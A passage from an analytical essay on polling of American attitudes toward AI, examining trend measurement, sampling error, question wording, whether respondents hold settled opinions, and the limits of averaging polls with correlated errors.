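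YouGov is almost the only good source for measuring change over time. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, and it too relies on questions that YouGov repeats. If recruitment, wording, scale and context stay the same, the difference between two readings reflects only chance and the change in opinion. YouGov's recruitment could bias every reading by ten points without distorting the trend, but a change in that bias would distort it, for example if bots joined the panel.

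Sampling error makes trends harder to detect than many readers realise. Jackman calculated that two polls of 1,200 people have only an even chance of detecting a real four-point change at the usual 95% confidence level. Detecting a four-point change 95% of the time takes about 4,000 people in each poll, and detecting a one-point change takes about 65,000. YouGov usually polls about 1,100 people, so two similar YouGov results don't show that opinion didn't change.

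YouGov's list is the best source for ranking AI among threats, although its latest results predate the warnings of September 2026. An open-ended question would better show which threats people already have in mind, but Rethink Priorities considered adding one to a large survey and found that reading all the answers would take too much time and money.

### Is the direction safer than the level?

Perhaps the exact percentages matter less than whether more Americans are negative or positive about AI. Roser makes a good case for this by comparing five surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. All five used probability samples of 1,320 to 3,488 adults. Their questions, answer options and results differed, but each found more people negative than positive. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's March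 poll found that 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

Errors in sampling are unlikely to have produced this pattern. To turn Quinnipiac's 21-point lead into a tie, more than 10% of the sample would have to switch sides, about three times the typical error in the election polls. People who like AI might be less willing to answer surveys, which would bias all five in the same direction, but the bias would have to be just as large.

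Roser's title goes a little too far, though. In 2025 Ipsos asked Americans whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 42% said yes and 41% no. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by the research firm Second Raven, put the same statement to 500 adults that October, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. Attitudes have cooled since. Some respondents may also have agreed because people tend to agree with survey statements, but this tendency would have to account for 30% of the sample to erase that lead. People evidently express a more favourable view of AI when asked about products than when asked about harm.

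None of the five surveys measured fear of extinction. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI because of jobs, schools or electricity bills. Roser separately cites Quinnipiac's 73% as evidence that worries extend to the most extreme risks, but restates it as the share who "believe there is a risk". That is a fair inference, though many of those respondents may think the risk is tiny.

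Whether more Americans fall on the worried side about extinction depends on the question. More people were concerned than unconcerned in Quinnipiac's September poll (73% to 25%) and in YouGov's spring survey (45% to 38%), although YouGov had found more people unconcerned in November 2023 (47% to 43%). The Argument found that only 27% of voters thought extinction likely, so more must have thought it unlikely unless at least 46% gave no opinion. Different pollsters can therefore agree that more Americans are concerned than unconcerned, but this doesn't show that more Americans think extinction likely than unlikely.

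### Did people have an opinion before the pollster asked?

A more radical doubt is whether people have an opinion to measure at all, since they may make up their answers when asked. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the research, gives one reason to take this doubt seriously: AI is a varied and shifting concept, so people have no fixed object to hold an opinion about. Annenberg's answers were also only moderately stable over four months, which supports the same doubt.

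The most striking evidence comes from Second Raven, in which an AI interviewer asked people what they had been picturing after they answered the question on benefits and drawbacks. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% said that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. A few words about society before the question might have changed the result considerably.

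Second Raven's conclusion that people's interpretation of "AI" entirely determined the outcome is stronger than its method allows. The firm didn't randomly assign people to different interpretations, and it asked for their reasons after they had answered. Someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify the answer. Two people who understand "AI" differently can also both hold settled views.

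Made-up opinions could explain small gaps between polls more easily than large ones. Suppose that a share *m* of the public has no settled view and gives whichever answer the wording suggests, while a share *p* of everyone else is concerned. The share expressing concern would range from (1 − *m*)*p* with the least alarming wording to (1 − *m*)*p* + *m* with the most alarming, so the widest possible gap is *m*. To explain all 46 points between The Argument and Quinnipiac, at least 46% of Americans would need to answer this way. To explain the gap between Quinnipiac and YouGov in September, 18% to 25% would be enough, which is believable given that 18% told YouGov in the spring that they weren't sure.

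People with settled views can also produce large gaps between polls by truthfully answering different questions. And even answers made up on the spot aren't pure guesswork. In 2023 far more people were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race than about aliens doing so, and since then concern about AI has risen by 19 points among liberals but not among conservatives. Guesswork alone wouldn't produce either pattern. Doubt about whether respondents hold settled views is a good reason to distrust a precise level from any single question, but a weaker reason to dismiss a shift of that size on a repeated question.

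### Is an average safer than a choice?

Averaging polls prevents people from picking the one that suits them, lets errors in opposite directions cancel, and reduces chance error. In an example from Jackman, a party has 53% support in a poll of 1,400 people and 50% in a poll of 2,500. Weighting each poll by its precision gives 51.1%, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 and 2.0 for the separate polls.

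The same formula gives a misleading answer for AI catastrophe. Combining The Argument's 27% of 3,008 voters, Politico's 63% of 2,064 adults and YouGov's 45% of 1,099 citizens gives 41%, with a margin of error of only 1.2 points, even though the nearest poll is four points away. The formula assumes that all three polls estimate the same quantity, so it ignores the large differences in wording, and it gives The Argument's question the most weight because The Argument interviewed the most people.

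A simple average has a different weakness. It depends on how many pollsters asked about concern and how many asked about likelihood, so it can change even when public opinion doesn't. With Quinnipiac's 73% added, the four polls average 52%. Leaving out The Argument raises the average to 60%, while leaving out Quinnipiac lowers it to 45%.

Averaging also can't remove errors that the polls share. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) attributes much of the overconfidence of election forecasts to treating polls as independent, and *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) warns that adding more surveys often fails to cancel errors that pollsters have in common. If each poll's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two polls' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *k* polls has a standard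 deviation of

σ × √(1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)ρ).

If five polls each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is 7.7 points, and even a thousand polls would bring it down only to 7.1. Nearly all polls on AI catastrophe name AI in the question, so they share at least one obvious error as measures of what people fear unprompted.

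Averaging makes sense for polls that ask the same question. YouGov found 43% in June 2025 and 45% in spring 2026. Averaging the two gives 44% and reduces the margin of error from about 3.8 points to 2.7. This assumes that opinion barely changed between the polls, and it does not reduce any error from YouGov's panel.
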